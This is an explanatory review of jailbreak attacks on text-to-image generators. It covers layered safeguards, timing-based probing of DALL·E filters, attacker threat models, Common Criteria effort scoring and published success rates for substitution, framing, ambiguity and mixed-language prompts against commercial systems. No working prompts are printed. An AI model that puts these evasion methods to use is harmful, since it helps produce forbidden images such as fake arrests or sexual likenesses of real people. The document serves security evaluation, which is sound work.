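# Threat models and practicality of jailbreak attacks on text-to-image generators

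## How image generators block unsafe requests

A text-to-image generator is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Google's Imagen, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E series, whose successor is ChatGPT Images. Most generators work in two steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an image model then builds a picture to match. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for the company's products alone.

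The companies that run text-to-image generators forbid some kinds of images, such as sexual images of real people, gore, extremist propaganda and faked political scenes, and build safeguards to block them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a generator produce an image its safeguards are meant to block. A jailbreak is harder or easier depending on which safeguards it has to get past, and a commercial system usually has several at different stages.

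### One request, layer by layer

A hosted service, which runs on the company's own computers, can reject a request before examining its words if the user's account is suspended or has sent too many requests. When Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) probed OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in *Exposing the Guardrails*, the error for sending requests too quickly came back before the system would have started generating an image. Account checks use a user's identity and history but don't assess what the current request means, and a new account has no history. Villa and colleagues point out that a well-funded attacker can rotate accounts and network addresses.

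Next, a prompt filter checks the text before an image is generated. The simplest kind is a blocklist of forbidden words. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on attacks against such filters, also lists text classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe prompts, and filters built on large language models. It describes prompt filters as the common first barrier because they need little computation. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement with keyword rules first and a check on meaning second. This description is based on a general model of such systems because companies do not publish the details.

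OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in April, describes text classifiers that refuse a request before it reaches the image model. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September, a language model does this job. The change matters because a blocklist stops innocent uses of a word and misses descriptions that avoid it, while a language model can assess the whole sentence. However, the language model still judges only the sentence, and the same sentence can produce quite different pictures.

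Some systems then rewrite the prompt. DALL·E 3 passed every request to a language model, which expanded short prompts into detailed descriptions because these give better pictures. This also worked as a safeguard, since the language model could refuse a request outright and often toned down those it didn't refuse. Villa and colleagues tested the effect on 33 harmful English prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted. They scored each prompt before and after rewriting with OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate tool that rates text in 11 categories of harm. The median overall size of the scores fell by 84%. ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses rewriting more deliberately as a safeguard in its "thinking mode", which adds reasoning and web search to image generation. OpenAI trained that mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones, so the user may get a different picture from the one requested.

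Developers can build some protection into the image model itself. They can remove explicit material from the training data, as OpenAI reports doing with safety classifiers. They can also try to erase a concept afterwards, either by training the model further or by steering generation away from it; *Mind the Gap* covers both approaches. Filtering the training data does little to stop the many forbidden pictures that combine permitted subjects. For example, a model that can draw a politician's face and a prison cell can probably draw a fake arrest.

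An output filter checks each generated image before the user sees it. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, this filter is what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which takes in both text and images and is trained in the company's content policies. It also checks everything that goes into the image tool, including photographs uploaded for editing, so it checks the text of a request again after the prompt filter. Version 2.5 added a joint analysis of the uploaded image and the instruction. This closes a gap, since a holiday photograph and a request to change someone's clothes can each look harmless alone.

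An output filter is harder to evade with clever wording than a prompt filter because it checks the image itself. In OpenAI's own tests, each of the two layers caught violating images that the other missed. But an image does not show whether the person in it consented, or whether someone plans to pass it off as news. Mustafa and colleagues similarly note that images whose harm is only implied can pass a visual check because nothing in them is explicit. The rules also have to anticipate the harm, since a filter for nudity and gore would pass an image that is dangerous because of the information it contains. OpenAI added a biological policy to the monitor after a bioweapons expert judged a few test images, such as infographics, accurate enough to help a novice make something dangerous.

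Companies could catch more unsafe requests by making every filter stricter, but they would also refuse more harmless ones. An OpenAI estimate gives some idea of how many false alarms a working filter can raise. In November 2026, the company released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If so, nearly half of the existing tool's flags caught almost no additional abusive images.

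The last layer is monitoring. A request that slips through, or a string of refusals, leaves a record that the company can review later. For biological misuse, OpenAI says it uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for continuing patterns, and it suspends some of the accounts they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, the announcement of the new classifier, also introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. According to Newsroom America, the service removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can bring longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Monitoring cannot take back a picture that a user has already saved, but it makes repeated attempts riskier, which matters a good deal for attacks that need hundreds of them.

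OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it, so the April stack is recent but no longer the newest.

### Finding the hidden filters of DALL·E

OpenAI said much less about DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and Villa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the safeguards of both using black-box access, meaning that they could send requests and observe the images or refusals that came back, as any customer can. They relied mainly on measuring how long refusals took. Checking words takes a fraction of a second, while a finished picture can be checked only after it has been generated, so the delay before a refusal is a clue to which layer refused.

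The researchers first tested whether DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 shared a filter. Of 84 harmful prompts sent to both, DALL·E 2 accepted 11 that DALL·E 3 rejected, and DALL·E 3 accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected. DALL·E 3 could still have been using the old filter but applying it after rewriting the prompts. To check this, the researchers gave DALL·E 2 100 of the most harmful rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted. It rejected 23 of them, so OpenAI had evidently not carried the old filter over.

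The timing of refusals then showed how the systems differed. DALL·E 2 rejected each of 25 forbidden words within a quarter of a second. When the researchers sent variants that a literal blocklist would miss, DALL·E 2 still refused, but it took longer and its response times varied more. It therefore probably uses a blocklist followed by a slower check. Villa and colleagues suggest that the slower check compares the prompt's embedding with those of known harmful content, but they say they cannot confirm this.

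DALL·E 3's quickest rejection took about a second, compared with roughly a seventh of a second for DALL·E 2, which is consistent with a system that rewrites the prompt before filtering it. DALL·E 3 also sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the identical text. This is consistent with a language model, whose output varies from run to run, but not with a blocklist. Most refusals came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful image. The researchers took this cluster as a sign of an output filter.

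A flaw in ChatGPT let Villa and colleagues time the prompt rewriting and the image generation separately, because the service at the time sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it. In 362 measurements on harmless requests, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with only five mistakes. They then collected 40 error messages. Those that mentioned content policy tended to come early. The vaguer ones, which mentioned only an issue, all came after the cutoff, when an image would already have existed. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, which acknowledged it in October 2024.

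DALL·E 2 appears to use a blocklist and other conventional filters. In DALL·E 3, a language model appears to refuse or soften requests, followed by a text filter and finally an image filter. There is decent evidence for the order of the layers, but how each layer works is more of a guess, which the researchers based partly on earlier papers and OpenAI's brief descriptions.

They also found weaknesses, most of which come from components that handle the same text differently. One weakness depended on the prompt's language. The researchers translated 42 harmful prompts into 26 languages besides English, and DALL·E 3 accepted noticeably more of them in some languages with little written material online. In the worst case, it produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as in English. That ratio is rough because each language had only 126 prompts, and not every language with little online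 material showed the effect. The likely cause is that language models get most of their safety training in English.

DALL·E 3's language model also interpreted negated phrases correctly, but the text encoder behind it largely ignored the negation. A request could therefore follow the rewriting rules and still produce an image they were meant to prevent. Attackers could also get the language model to reveal its instructions, and could roughly estimate from response times how far a failed request had got.

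Villa and colleagues proposed simple fixes: a service could delay each refusal for as long as generating an image would take, translate prompts into a language its filters cover well before checking them, and hide the rewritten prompt from users. The experiments date from 2024, so the same gaps may no longer exist in ChatGPT Images. The general problem is harder to fix because any system that combines separately trained parts can produce conflicting results between them.

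### When the user controls the filters

All of this applies only when the company runs the system. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Stable Diffusion is the standard example. Its developers supplied an output filter, but the filter is separate software that users can leave out. A user running their own copy also has no account to suspend, and no company keeps a record of their requests.

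The only remaining protection is whatever filtered training data or concept erasure has built into the weights. This protection is not secure either, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further on images they choose. Someone who wants forbidden images and has a capable open-weight model may not need a jailbreak.

Villa and colleagues argue that hosted systems are still the greater concern, because they give people with no technical skill better images and access to powerful hardware. That argument was fair for DALL·E 3, but it gets weaker as open-weight models improve. The existence of other models doesn't matter to a company that wants to know whether its own safeguards work.

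Many papers test their attacks on Stable Diffusion because it is free, stable and easy to study. When Mustafa and colleagues compared their attacks with earlier ones, they used Stable Diffusion version 1.4 and measured success with three separate image classifiers, which a person making pictures at home would have no reason to run. Such a test can show which attack is better at getting past a given check, but it is weak evidence about how hard a commercial service is to break, because a service has more layers of checks and the attacker cannot inspect them.

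### What counts as a jailbreak

Image generators sometimes produce unpleasant pictures without a jailbreak because the system allows the request. Villa and colleagues describe an earlier study of Stable Diffusion's filter, which found that it mainly blocked sexual content and often let violent or disturbing images through. A user who asked that system for a gory scene and got one had not bypassed any safeguard, and any fault lay in the choice of what to block.

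Unsafe output that nobody asked for is a different kind of failure. If a person requests a beach scene and gets a nude figure, the model and the output filter have both failed, but nobody has attacked the system. A company would try to fix this through the training data and the output filter, since catching hostile users would not help.

A system may also accept a harmful prompt but return a mild image, as DALL·E 3 often did after softening the text. Acceptance of the prompt is then no evidence of a jailbreak, which requires the system to produce a forbidden image. One earlier study, also described by Villa and colleagues, gave four models prompts that came partly from fringe internet forums and classified 14.56% of the resulting images as unsafe. This figure gives an indication of what those models will draw, but it does not show how often a user had to get around a safeguard.

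Researchers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attempts that succeed. The rate means little unless researchers define an attempt. Mustafa and colleagues use a version called ASR-N, in which a prompt succeeds if at least one of N images made from it gets past the filters and shows restricted content. If each image has a chance *p* of success, and the images are independent, the chance that a prompt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. A prompt that works one time in four has an expected success rate of 25% when researchers count single images and about 68% when they allow four. The rate also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an image breaks the rule, and judges often disagree.

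## Describing the attacker: access, knowledge, skill, resources and aim

A success rate also depends on what the attacker can do. An attack that works on most prompts but takes 300 tries for each one is a serious problem for a service that lets a customer make 300 bad requests, but a minor one for a service that closes the account after ten. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access, knowledge, skill and resources they have, and what they aim to do. If researchers write it before the test, they cannot choose the assumptions afterwards to suit the result.

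A threat model is testable if it is specific enough for someone else to run the same test. "A malicious user tries to make harmful images" is too vague. A testable version might describe a person with no programming experience, one consumer account and only public information, who has two hours and 50 requests to make a realistic picture of a particular politician under arrest. The attempt fails if the company suspends the account or if most judges on a panel don't recognise the politician. A reader who thinks 50 requests is too few can repeat the test with 500.

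Much of the vocabulary for describing attackers comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it adds the goal of misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. Jailbreaks of image generators belong under that goal.

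### The parts of a threat model

An attacker's access limits what they can do with their knowledge, skill and resources. In a consumer app, the attacker types a prompt and sees a picture or a refusal. A paid API lets a program send the requests, which makes automation easy. According to NIST, such access varies in how much control users have over generation and how much information they get back. A risk score returned with each refusal would help an attacker far more than a refusal alone, because it would show whether a change of wording had helped.

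Some attackers also use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that they control. They often choose a freely available text encoder, because they can run it on their own computer without risking a ban. An attacker with the target's full weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and can usually remove the safeguards altogether.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and grey-box for anything in between. Papers on image generators usually use "white-box" more narrowly, to mean access to weights and gradients. But anyone with an ordinary account can know the order of the filters in ChatGPT Images 2.0, because OpenAI has published it. Someone with the full weights of Stable Diffusion may know nothing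 about the filters that a company has added to its own hosted copy.

Skill can mean programming ability or a good sense of how a generator responds to words. The hardware needed ranges from a phone to a rack of data-centre graphics cards, and the cost depends on that hardware and the number of requests.

The number of tries matters because each refusal can draw attention. NIST lists bans, identity checks and limits on total requests among the possible defences. If each refused request has a chance *b* of ending the account, the account stays open after *k* refusals with probability (1 − *b*)^*k*. With a hypothetical *b* of 1%, that probability is about 90% after ten refusals but only about 5% after 300. A real service would probably look at the pattern of requests instead of treating each refusal separately. Outsiders usually have to guess how many refusals a company tolerates, so a threat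 model should specify a limit and whether the attacker can open new accounts.

Finally, an attack's success can depend heavily on the attacker's aim. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite prompts until they got past a generator's safeguards. Against a defence that steers Stable Diffusion away from listed concepts, their method succeeded 62% of the time for violent images but only 11% for images of two well-known politicians. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since each category had its own automatic classifier.

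They also found that success rose when they put less weight on keeping the picture close to the original request. So an attacker who would accept any forbidden image has an easier job than one who wants a particular scene. An attacker who wants a real person's likeness also needs the face to be recognisable, and one who wants thousands of images needs a method that keeps working while the company watches the account.

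### Four kinds of attacker

The profiles below are illustrative, and recorded misuse is the real check on them.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge of the filters | Skill and equipment | Tries | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Consumer app, one account | Whatever the refusals reveal | No special skill; a phone | A handful | Any forbidden image, often from curiosity |
| Persistent hobbyist | Consumer app, perhaps a paid interface, open-weight models at home | Forum tips and published papers | Writes prompts well and can run other people's code; a gaming computer | Dozens to hundreds, over weeks | A chosen scene or a particular person |
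| Organised abuser | Many accounts, paid interfaces, open-weight models | Shared methods and results of earlier attempts | Can recruit or pay for skill; rented hardware | Thousands, with new accounts to replace banned ones | Real people's likenesses or large volume |
| Research team | Paid interfaces and full weights of open models | Papers, system cards and sometimes the company's help | Experts; data-centre graphics cards | Thousands, often on their own copy of a model | Measuring weaknesses across many prompts |

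The research team has the most skill. Unlike the other attackers, it aims to find a method that works across a set of perhaps a hundred prompts, and it has no use for any single picture. An abuser targeting one victim needs only one prompt that works once.

### What the label "black-box" can hide

Papers often sum up the attacker's access as "black-box", but researchers use the label for attackers with very different amounts of help.

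*PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who sees only the target's images. The method also needs a second generator, without safeguards, to produce the picture the attacker wants, which it then compares with the target's images. In the main experiments the second generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and one of the targets was the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers also tried PixArt, which has a different design. The method estimates gradients without access to the target's internals by adjusting its own settings in two opposite directions and comparing the resulting images. Each estimate therefore needs at least two calls to the target, and it is zero if the safeguards block both images.

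Cao and colleagues more realistically assume that the attacker doesn't know what defences the target has. However, their attacker has an undefended generator, a language model without safety training, and data-centre graphics cards. By default, the language model writes 30 versions of each starting prompt in each of ten rounds, which requires about 300 target calls per prompt, or 28,500 for the 95 prompts in their main test. On DALL·E 3, they used ten prompts, and 31% of the final images counted as successes, compared with less than 5% for every rival method. These results show what a well-equipped team can do if its account stays open.

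An attack that makes no calls to the target when it is run may have needed many while it was being prepared. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box attackers from "no-box" ones, who have no contact with the target and work only on a surrogate or a language model. They present their method, PromptTune, as query-free. This is true of its simplest version, which just asks an ordinary language model to rewrite the prompt.

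The stronger versions first learn from 66,000 examples, each of which requires testing two rewritten prompts on the target, for a total of about 132,000 target calls. The paper's limitations section describes this requirement as substantial. With the extra access, the strongest trained version got 71% of one set of 100 prompts past a text classifier, compared with 24% for the simplest version.

Ready-made seed prompts can also help an attacker. Cao and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both took their nudity prompts from I2P, a public collection that earlier researchers had assembled. Jiang and colleagues used PromptTune's output as the starting point for SneakyPrompt, an older automated search. Against an image filter, with short prompts, this reduced the average number of calls to the target from 8.73 to 1.15. The lower figure excludes the calls used to train PromptTune.

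The label "black-box" can cover attackers with access to a filter's scores. NIST's account of black-box attacks includes attackers who see a model's confidence scores as well as those who see only its final decision. Computation on the attacker's own machine is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a count of calls to the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK* that evaluations of black-box attacks should take this running time into account.

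A paper would be more informative if it listed what the attacker started with, what the target returned for each request, and how many calls to the target the whole project used, including those made during training.

### Discovering an attack and reusing it

Many of these requirements apply only to the first person to find an attack. The evaluation methodology of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for judging the security of IT products, assumes that the discoverer then has a step-by-step script that works on other copies of the product. It also notes that attackers need less expertise once someone else has made and freely distributed a tool.

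People who attack image generators may share a finished prompt, a program that finds prompts, or a trained model that writes them. A finished prompt takes almost no skill to use, but it produces only the scene its author intended, and the company running the generator can block it once it is public. A program is more flexible, but each new user has to get it running and may have to repeat the search for each picture.

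After training, Cao and colleagues' language model needs only one pass to rewrite a new prompt. Against the filter built into Stable Diffusion 1.4, it succeeded on 38% of 94 prompts it had not seen in training, compared with 43% of the training prompts. An attacker who obtained the trained model would get most of its benefit without making the thousands of calls to the target that training required.

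Attack developers have some control over how easily others can reuse their attacks. Jiang and colleagues published their code but plan to restrict access to the trained model and its training data. Another attacker can follow their method but has to repeat most of the calls to the target model.

A threat model for a resource-intensive attack should state both the effort needed to discover it and the effort needed to use it, since different people may do each. A research team might spend months developing an attack that a hobbyist can then run in a weekend. An evaluation that counted only the team's effort would greatly understate how practical the attack is.

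### Scoring the effort

Under Common Criteria, evaluators score how demanding an attack is by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. A total of 0–9 means an attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

Window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies they need, since some hardware attacks destroy the copy. For a hosted image generator, the closest equivalent of a destroyed copy is probably a lost account. An attack that needs fewer than ten accounts would count as easy, and one that needs 100 or more would count as difficult.

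The scores below are illustrative. The plain-language attack assumes that a person without special skills finds a working prompt in one evening. The optimisation attack assumes that an expert spends up to three months writing a program that searches for prompts on a public text encoder, then briefly tries the results on the target. Common Criteria adds the time to find an attack to the time to carry it out. The last column adapts this method by counting only the time after someone else has published the program.

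| Factor (points available) | Plain-language attack, from scratch | Optimisation attack, from scratch | Optimisation attack, published program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (0–19) | 0: one evening | 10: up to three months | 1: up to a week |
| Expertise (0–8) | 0: layman | 6: expert | 3: proficient |
| Knowledge of the product (0–11) | 0: public | 0: public | 0: public |
| Window of opportunity (0–10) | 1: easy | 1: easy | 1: easy |
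| Equipment (0–9) | 0: standard | 4: specialised | 0: standard |
| Total | 1: Basic | 21: High | 5: Basic |

Publishing the optimisation attack lowers its rating from High to Basic. Even if a rented graphics card counted as specialised equipment, the last column would total 9 and stay in the lowest band. Pasting in a finished prompt would score about the same as the plain-language attack.

The totals are sensitive to the estimates behind them. If the expert needed two weeks instead of three months, the total in the middle column would fall to 13, which is two bands lower. Common Criteria says that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its worked example, in which an attacker guesses a short numerical password in about 42 hours, gives a total of 1, although a strict reading of the table gives 2.

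An attack with a high score can also work poorly. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are optimisation attacks that search on a surrogate text encoder, by default for 3,000 and 1,000 steps per prompt respectively. Jiang and colleagues tried both against a text classifier, and on one set of 100 prompts neither attack got any through, although ten of the original prompts passed unchanged. The optimised prompts were often unreadable, which made them easy for the classifier to spot.

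Common Criteria is also stricter than most AI evaluations. A product fails all five of the standard's resistance levels if any attack in the Basic band succeeds, so a generator with one working plain-language jailbreak would fail however well it resisted optimisation attacks. This rule suits a lock that either opens or stays shut better than an image generator, where the same prompt may work once in twenty tries. The standard's basic scoring model also leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely events.

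### Do real attackers compute gradients?

It is unclear whether anyone outside research uses optimisation attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers on machine-learning systems generally prefer simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They also studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a few of the others closely and found tricks that had been around for decades.

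Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. A deployed system also has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Facebook's spam detection, for example, uses its first layers to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers use a poor measure of the resources an attack needs, because they count queries and ignore people's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so the winning attack may well have taken more human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers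 on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

They concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* gives some support to their wider point. It tested attacks on commercial image classifiers and found the attacks less effective than research papers had reported.

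The argument is still made in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to dismiss gradient attacks on network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders cannot access the model's gradients and the systems are not designed for outsiders to query. Those reasons are weaker for image generators, because the companies invite the public to send requests and answer within seconds, and anyone can download an open-weight model to practise on. The incident database is also weaker evidence here, since someone who makes a forbidden picture at home has no reason to report how they did it.

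The best reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that an attacker can benefit from gradients without computing any. A researcher can run the optimisation on an open-weight model and publish the resulting prompt for others to paste. NIST describes this route for language models, where some attacks found on open-weight models also work on closed ones. Attackers may also be able to replace the gradients with trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who runs much the same search with randomly chosen changes, but it assumes this behaviour rather than documenting it.

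Testing with gradients can also be useful even if no attacker uses them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They showed that some defences made gradients useless to the standard attacks but left the underlying weakness in place. They got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year by adapting their attacks. NIST likewise recommends white-box tests to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

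The two positions are compatible. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the paper with Apruzzese and the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about what most attackers do, which is a good reason to start by testing attacks that need few resources. But that doesn't show that attacks needing many resources will still need them after publication.

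How much the reply matters for image generators depends on transfer, or whether an attack made on one system works on another. The evidence so far is mixed. When Cao and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell on DALL·E 3, it succeeded 0.67% of the time. But Ring-A-Bell finds its prompts by searching on a public text encoder and doesn't adapt them to the target's filters, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that do.

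## Attacks written in plain language

A plain-language attack is a readable prompt that a person writes without algorithms or special tools. It takes little more than an account and some imagination. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right that attackers choose the easiest method that works, most people who attack an image generator will start with one.

### Why rewording can work

A prompt filter classifies a request by its wording and apparent purpose, while the image model generates a picture of the scene described. Very different descriptions can produce similar pictures, so a filter trained mostly on openly harmful text may block one description and miss another.

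Researchers have many names for these attacks, but most belong to a few families. Framing places the scene in a respectable setting, such as art, education or fashion, so that the request seems legitimate. Substitution replaces content a filter would block with something that looks similar or sounds harmless. Ambiguity leaves the viewer to infer the harmful meaning.

Each family of attacks works best against a different safeguard. Framing does not affect a simple blocklist but can mislead a filter that considers purpose. Substitution easily gets past a blocklist. Ambiguous prompts are the most likely to get past an output filter. Mustafa and colleagues match attacks to safeguards in much the same way, but they ran no experiment that isolated a single safeguard.

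### What volunteers found

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that provides the best evidence on which attacks a crowd can find. In the first round, from July to October 2023, volunteers tried to get unsafe images using prompts that looked safe. For each prompt, they saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and they could submit any they considered harmful. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted an image. Five professional raters then checked each of the 1,518 submissions.

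The researchers compared the raters' judgements with those of proprietary safety classifiers, five for text and seven for images. They counted a prompt or image as unsafe if fewer than three raters called it safe. About 48% of the submitted prompts were unsafe, and the text classifiers missed 69% of those. About 70% of the images were unsafe, and the image classifiers missed only 14%. This pattern would be expected if rewording fools prompt filters much more than output filters. The percentages don't carry over to a working service, because the contest asked for prompts that looked safe and the classifiers were not the filters of the systems under attack.

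Classifying prompts more accurately would not have stopped every attack. The raters and the text classifiers both judged 657 prompts safe, but the raters considered the images unsafe for 64% of them. These cases made up more than a quarter of all submissions.

Some of these cases were probably accidents, not jailbreaks. Participants marked half of their submissions as using no particular attack, often because they couldn't tell why the model had failed. But anyone who finds such a prompt by chance can reuse it deliberately.

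Quaye and colleagues also found two groups of methods in the participants' explanations that the contest's organisers had not listed. One was word play, which included negated phrases that the models ignored and vague phrases that the models filled in with a stereotype. The other relied on knowledge of a religion, culture or history, such as a phrase with a second meaning that only some communities know. An automated test would have difficulty finding these attacks, because it can count only the harms its judge can detect. The text classifiers did especially badly on coded language and on harmless objects that resemble forbidden ones.

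Either the professional raters also missed some harms, or the participants reported too many. Participants labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters saw that harm in only three. For sexually explicit images the counts were close, at 821 and 769 respectively. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they regard as a stereotype.

About 70% of the participants came from North America and Europe and almost none from Africa. A successor project, described in *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), tried to correct this by collecting 26,139 submissions from university students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. Many of the students' complaints were about breaches of religious or local custom, which fall outside the usual safety categories and so may not count as jailbreaks.

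Many of the students mixed English with a local language, as they would in conversation. Rastogi and colleagues translated the non-English parts into English and compared how filters judged the two versions. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, passed 39% of the mixed prompts whose English versions it flagged. For Perspective API, a tool that detects toxic language, the figure was 25%.

Those figures make the effect look larger than it was. Perspective API passed 5.27% of all the prompts only in their mixed form, but another 4.97% only in English. Mixing languages made the filter less consistent but hardly more lenient overall. An attacker can still exploit this inconsistency by trying both versions and keeping whichever gets through.

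Collecting prompts from people is slow, so later projects have tried to automate it. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to expand 1,000 of the contest's prompts into 27,650 in about 12 hours.

### Five strategies on four commercial systems

*Adversarial Nibbler* shows what kinds of prompt can work, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they work on a particular service. Mustafa and colleagues tried to measure this in April 2026. They assumed an attacker who writes ordinary prompts in the public interface, leaves the safety settings at their defaults, and has neither optimisation software nor access to the model's internals.

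Mustafa, Ye and colleagues tested five strategies. Three are forms of framing: artistic reframing, pseudo-educational framing and a lifestyle strategy that hides the restricted element in a long description of fashion or décor. The other two are material substitution and ambiguous action. They had already described all five in *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025), but without success rates for image generators.

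The researchers made 3,000 attempts, 150 with each strategy on each of four systems: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49.33% for the lifestyle strategy to 74% for material substitution, both on Sora. Material substitution was the most successful strategy on every system.

They also ran the strategies on an old version of Stable Diffusion to compare them with six more technical attacks. They scored the results by ASR-N, using three image classifiers as judges and setting N to four or one. The table gives the range across the commercial systems and the average across the three classifiers, both as printed and as recomputed from the paper's columns.

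| Strategy | Commercial systems, range (%) | Stable Diffusion, four images: printed average (%) | Recomputed (%) | Stable Diffusion, one image: printed average (%) | Recomputed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 69.33–74.00 | 71.50 | 71.64 | 51.58 | 52.60 |
| Artistic reframing | 59.67–69.33 | 50.25 | 53.58 | 27.65 | 29.82 |
| Ambiguous action | 58.67–63.00 | 48.05 | 52.96 | 26.68 | 27.26 |
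| Pseudo-educational framing | 50.00–56.67 | 47.91 | 51.97 | 25.52 | 26.43 |
| Lifestyle | 49.33–54.00 | 35.54 | 45.53 | 16.38 | 16.40 |

The strongest technical attack in the comparison was PLA, Lyu and colleagues' method, which estimates gradients from the target's images and averaged 86.56% over four images. Material substitution came within 15 points of PLA without estimating gradients, and Mustafa and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that low-effort attacks can be quite effective.

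### Problems with the numbers

All ten printed averages for the plain-language strategies are too low, by as much as ten points for the lifestyle strategy over four images. As printed, only material substitution beats Ring-A-Bell, an optimisation attack that averages 50.53%, and the lifestyle strategy falls below SneakyPrompt, an automated search that averages 37.89%. After correction, four of the five strategies beat Ring-A-Bell and all five beat SneakyPrompt. Because the errors weaken the paper's own case, carelessness is a likelier explanation than exaggeration.

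A more serious weakness of the comparison is that Mustafa and colleagues evidently copied the results for the six technical attacks from Lyu and colleagues' paper instead of running the attacks again. The numbers match digit for digit. Mustafa and colleagues write that they used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their table lists 1.5. Lyu and colleagues used both versions, which may explain the discrepancy. If the new tests did use version 1.4, the table compares attacks on two different models.

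The prompts probably also differed. Lyu and colleagues' figures come from 100 nudity prompts, while Mustafa and colleagues describe using prompts covering both nudity and violence. They also left out the better of PLA's two variants on this test, which averaged 91.45%. That widens the gap between PLA and material substitution to about 20 points.

PLA does less well on a commercial system, DALL·E 3, where its two variants succeeded between 37% and 52% of the time in a test with 20 prompts per category and six human judges. Most of the success rates for plain-language attacks on commercial systems are higher, but the services, prompts and judges were all different, so the figures don't show which kind of attack works better.

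Four of the 20 success rates for the commercial systems don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 attempts. For example, Grok's 63% for ambiguous action would require 94.5 successes. All 20 rates would be possible with 300 judgements, so perhaps two people judged every attempt and the researchers averaged their verdicts, but the paper doesn't mention this. Grok is also missing from the paper's list of models tested. The abstract's headline figure of 74.47% is for Stable Diffusion, not a commercial system, and comes from only one of the three classifiers.

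It is also unclear what counted as an attempt. On Stable Diffusion, the lifestyle strategy worked for about 16% of single images. On the commercial systems, which should have had more safeguards, it worked about half the time. Each commercial attempt may have produced several images, or the researchers may have used better prompts or a more lenient standard. They don't say whether they discarded prompts that failed in early trials, which would raise the success rate.

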